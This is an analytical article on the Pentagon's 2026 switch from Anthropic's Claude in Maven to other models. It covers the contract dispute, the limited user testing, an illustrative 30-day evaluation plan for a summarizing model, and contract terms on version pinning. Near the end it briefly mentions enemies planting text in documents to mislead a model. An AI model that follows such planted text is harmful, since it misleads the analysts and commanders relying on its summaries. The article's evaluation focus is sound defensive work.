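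Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. Its output could still matter a great deal. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

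The dispute was about contract terms. Anthropic wanted to rule out the use of its model for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the limits concerned broad areas of use and "not operational decision-making", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

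At the end of February, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon began a six-month phase-out. A district judge struck down the blacklisting on August 27 (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). An appeals court upheld it on September 25 (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

The work around installing another model was harder than the installation itself, which a source close to Palantir described to Scientific American as simple. In mid-March Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported, citing sources, that Palantir had used Anthropic's programming tool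 to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows and would have to rebuild parts of the software. One contractor expected recertification to take months, and the head of another company said it could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel.

On May 1 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other companies for its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Maven still relied heavily on Claude in late May. On September 10, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude, that the rest would follow by the end of the month, and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If both the late-May account and Michael's are right, Maven probably switched in June or July, three to five months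 after Hegseth's declaration.

The Pentagon finished replacing Anthropic's tools roughly a month after its original deadline. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report from October 5, said that the Pentagon had stopped using them. Belfiore's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (2026) reported that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, later said the change had not hampered operations. He may be right, but he speaks for a contractor that sells the platform.

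### Preferences without scores

The Pentagon involved operators early. Three days after Hegseth's declaration, it began asking 25 "power users" in five regional commands to try models from OpenAI, Google and others, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). The models responded differently to the same prompts, and adjusting the prompts for each model improved the results. A senior official declined to share measurements or rankings but said the department might publish the final evaluation.

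The test design, as far as it is known, can't show how well Maven's users would perform with a new model. The tests ran on a separate platform, so they left out Maven's own displays and workflows. Their purpose was to find the models that best supported operations, but the official described only what users preferred. With 25 users, even preferences are hard to measure. If 15 users chose one model and 10 chose the other, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 42% of the time. The split would have to be at least 18 to 7 to meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

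In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both. These preferences matter because people avoid tools they dislike. But an analyst may prefer a summary because it is short and confident, and it could read that way because the model left out a warning about an unreliable source.

Kahn told Scientific American that people would check for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones. The drone aid had the same problem on a smaller scale. Power users are well suited to detect it, but the testers would have to score the power users' work with the replacement and compare it with their work using Claude.

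Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department has not added enough staff or infrastructure to evaluate all the vendors it has approved. They also say that rushed testing defeats its own purpose, because operators bypass systems they don't trust. Michael's case for having several vendors is still strong. The Pentagon was exposed to the dispute because it depended on a single model, and it would have been equally exposed if that model had fallen behind its rivals.

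### Drafts, summaries and targets

The evidence needed before a switch depends on what happens to the model's output next.

| Use | How an error does harm | Evidence before a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting text | A writer overlooks a mistake in a draft | Regression tests on typical documents and a trial by a few regular users |
| Summarizing intelligence | A reader relies on the summary and never sees the missing fact | Regression tests on key facts, expert comparison with the originals and a short team test |
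| Proposing targets | Reviewers approve a wrong target under time pressure | All of the above, and a full team trial with the people who review and approve targets |

Most drafting is low-risk because the writer knows what the text should say and reads it before it goes out, but orders can be an exception. In May the department told Congress that nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks, Military Times reported. That work traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. If a new model copied a grid reference wrongly into an order for a real operation, soldiers could end up in the wrong place. A program should check names, numbers and locations in such documents against their sources, whichever model drafted them.

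Summaries carry more risk because people read them instead of the original. An analyst may check an invented fact because it looks odd, but nothing in the summary shows that a fact was left out.

When a model proposes targets, a small change in the pattern of its errors can do severe harm. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, so 20 teams sharing the reviews around the clock would have just under 29 minutes per target. Suppose the old and new models are equally accurate, and each gets 2% of its proposals wrong, or 20 in a thousand. If reviewers who know the old model catch 90% of its errors, two get through. If they catch only 60% of the new model's errors, eight get through.

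When the old model is no longer available, the alternative to a new one may be searching by hand in Excel. A new model that is slightly worse than the old one may then still be worth having for summaries, and the short team test should include some work without any AI for comparison. For targets, going back to slower methods until a trial is complete means fewer strikes in a day, and a commander may have good reason to object, but an untested model would make its first mistakes with live targets.

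### A 30-day test plan for a summarizing model

The following plan is an illustration that no military is known to use, and its numbers are starting points. It assumes that a unit wants to replace the model that summarizes its intelligence reports and can still use the old one. Day 1 is the day the new model becomes available on the network where analysts will use it, after the security review.

Before day 1, analysts choose 200 old reports and list five key facts in each. Of these 1,000 facts, 300 are high-consequence, such as locations and warnings about doubtful sources. The analysts also set aside 50 other reports for adjusting prompts, so that engineers don't tune them to the 200 test reports.

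| Days | Work | Reason to stop or fix the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Run both models on the fixed task set | The new model loses more than 12 of the 300 high-consequence facts |
| 6–11 | Experts review the two models' summaries side by side | The same serious error appears three times |
| 12–15 | Adjust prompts, repeat the failed tests and write the release note | The errors remain |
| 16–17 | Two-day test with eight analysts | Their score falls by more than five percentage points |
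| 18–19 | Analyse the results and prepare the first unit | Analysts object for reasons that nobody has examined |
| 20–28 | Limited release to one unit, with daily checks | Two serious errors of the same kind |
| 29–30 | Write up the evidence and decide | Any required result is missing |

On days 1 to 5, each model summarizes every report three times, because its answers vary. The summaries then need 6,000 checks for key facts, which take 25 hours at 15 seconds each. Another language model could check the summaries first, but people would have to review a sample of its results and check all the high-consequence facts.

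For the side-by-side review, two experts compare each model's summaries of 100 reports with the originals, without knowing which model wrote which summary. They look mainly for invented statements and misleading emphasis, which can't be found by checking against a list of key facts. They record serious errors separately from which summary they prefer. At ten minutes a report, the review takes each expert almost 17 hours.

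In the two-day team test, each of the eight analysts works through 24 sets of reports at normal speed, half with each model, and can open the originals. After each set, the analyst answers five questions a commander would ask, such as which bridges are still open. This produces 480 answers per model and takes 96 hours of analyst time, at half an hour per set.

Suppose analysts get 90% of the answers right with the old model. Answers about the same set of reports are related, so the 480 answers may give only as much information as about 240 independent ones. The five-point rule would then reject a model that causes no loss about 3% of the time. It would catch a ten-point loss about 94% of the time, but a five-point loss only half the time. The test therefore screens for large losses and is weaker than the rule for the drone aid, which required the whole interval to lie within the limit.

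The limited release takes place in a unit whose conclusions another team reviews before anyone acts on them. Experts check 20 of the model's summaries a day against the originals. On day 30, the decision is whether to release the model more widely, keep it in the first unit or return to the old model. If evidence is missing, the old model should stay, so that a delay in testing doesn't result in approval of the new one.

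Even if the experts find no serious errors in 180 summaries over nine days, the true rate could still be almost 1.7%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a unit that reads 500 summaries a month would get about eight with serious errors. The plan also can't show whether analysts will stop opening the originals after three months of good summaries. It doesn't cover text that an enemy plants in documents to mislead the model, unless specialists add such cases to the task set.

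The results also apply only to summaries. If a commander begins to use the same model to rank targets, the program needs the evidence required for that use, even if the vendor has changed nothing.

### Contract terms for model changes

A program can follow this plan only if the vendor lets it control when the model changes. The most important contract term is a pinned version, meaning a named version that the vendor leaves unchanged until the customer agrees to switch. The pin should also cover the standing instructions, filters and settings, because each of them can change a summary. Running 50 reports from the task set each week would help detect an unannounced change, if the program already knows how much the results normally vary.

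The contract should require the vendor to give notice of any change, describing what has changed and any known losses in performance. The test plan needs at least thirty days' notice, and the security review may need more. Urgent security fixes need a shorter notice period, after which the vendor should provide both the old and new versions so that testers can compare them. The contract also has to define which changes require notice, because NSPM-11, the White House memorandum, doesn't specify this.

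Vendors have reason to resist pinning because running old versions takes computing power and staff. Pinned models also become outdated. A fair compromise might be to pin each version for six months and let the program pay for an extension.

The contract should guarantee access to the old model during the test and for about three months afterwards, even if the two parties are in dispute, in case the program needs to roll back. Amodei said in March that Anthropic and the Pentagon had discussed a "smooth transition", and the six-month phase-out gave the department time to run Claude alongside its replacements. If the program must give up the old model permanently, testers should first run it on the whole task set and save the outputs. They can then still count the replacement's new errors on those reports, but not on later ones.

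Access to usage data is harder to arrange. According to Breaking Defense, OpenAI says data from GenAI.mil stays in the government's environment and does not train its public or commercial models. This protects secrets, but it probably also means the company sees few of its model's failures there. The government should therefore own the logs, including each prompt, output, model version and user correction. It can then remove anything secret and send the vendor selected examples of errors.

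The government should also own its prompts and workflows and keep them in a form that works with other models. It will still have to adjust them, as the 25 power users found, but it won't have to rebuild them from nothing.

Having several vendors makes the sudden loss of one less damaging, but it multiplies the testing. Michael expected rivals to release new models every month or two. If three vendors each release one every two months, a unit that tests them all would spend 1,728 hours of analyst time a year on 18 versions, at 96 hours each. It would do better to choose a main model and one backup for each important use and update each twice a year. That takes 384 hours, and if the main vendor drops out, the analysts can switch the same day to a model they have already worked with.
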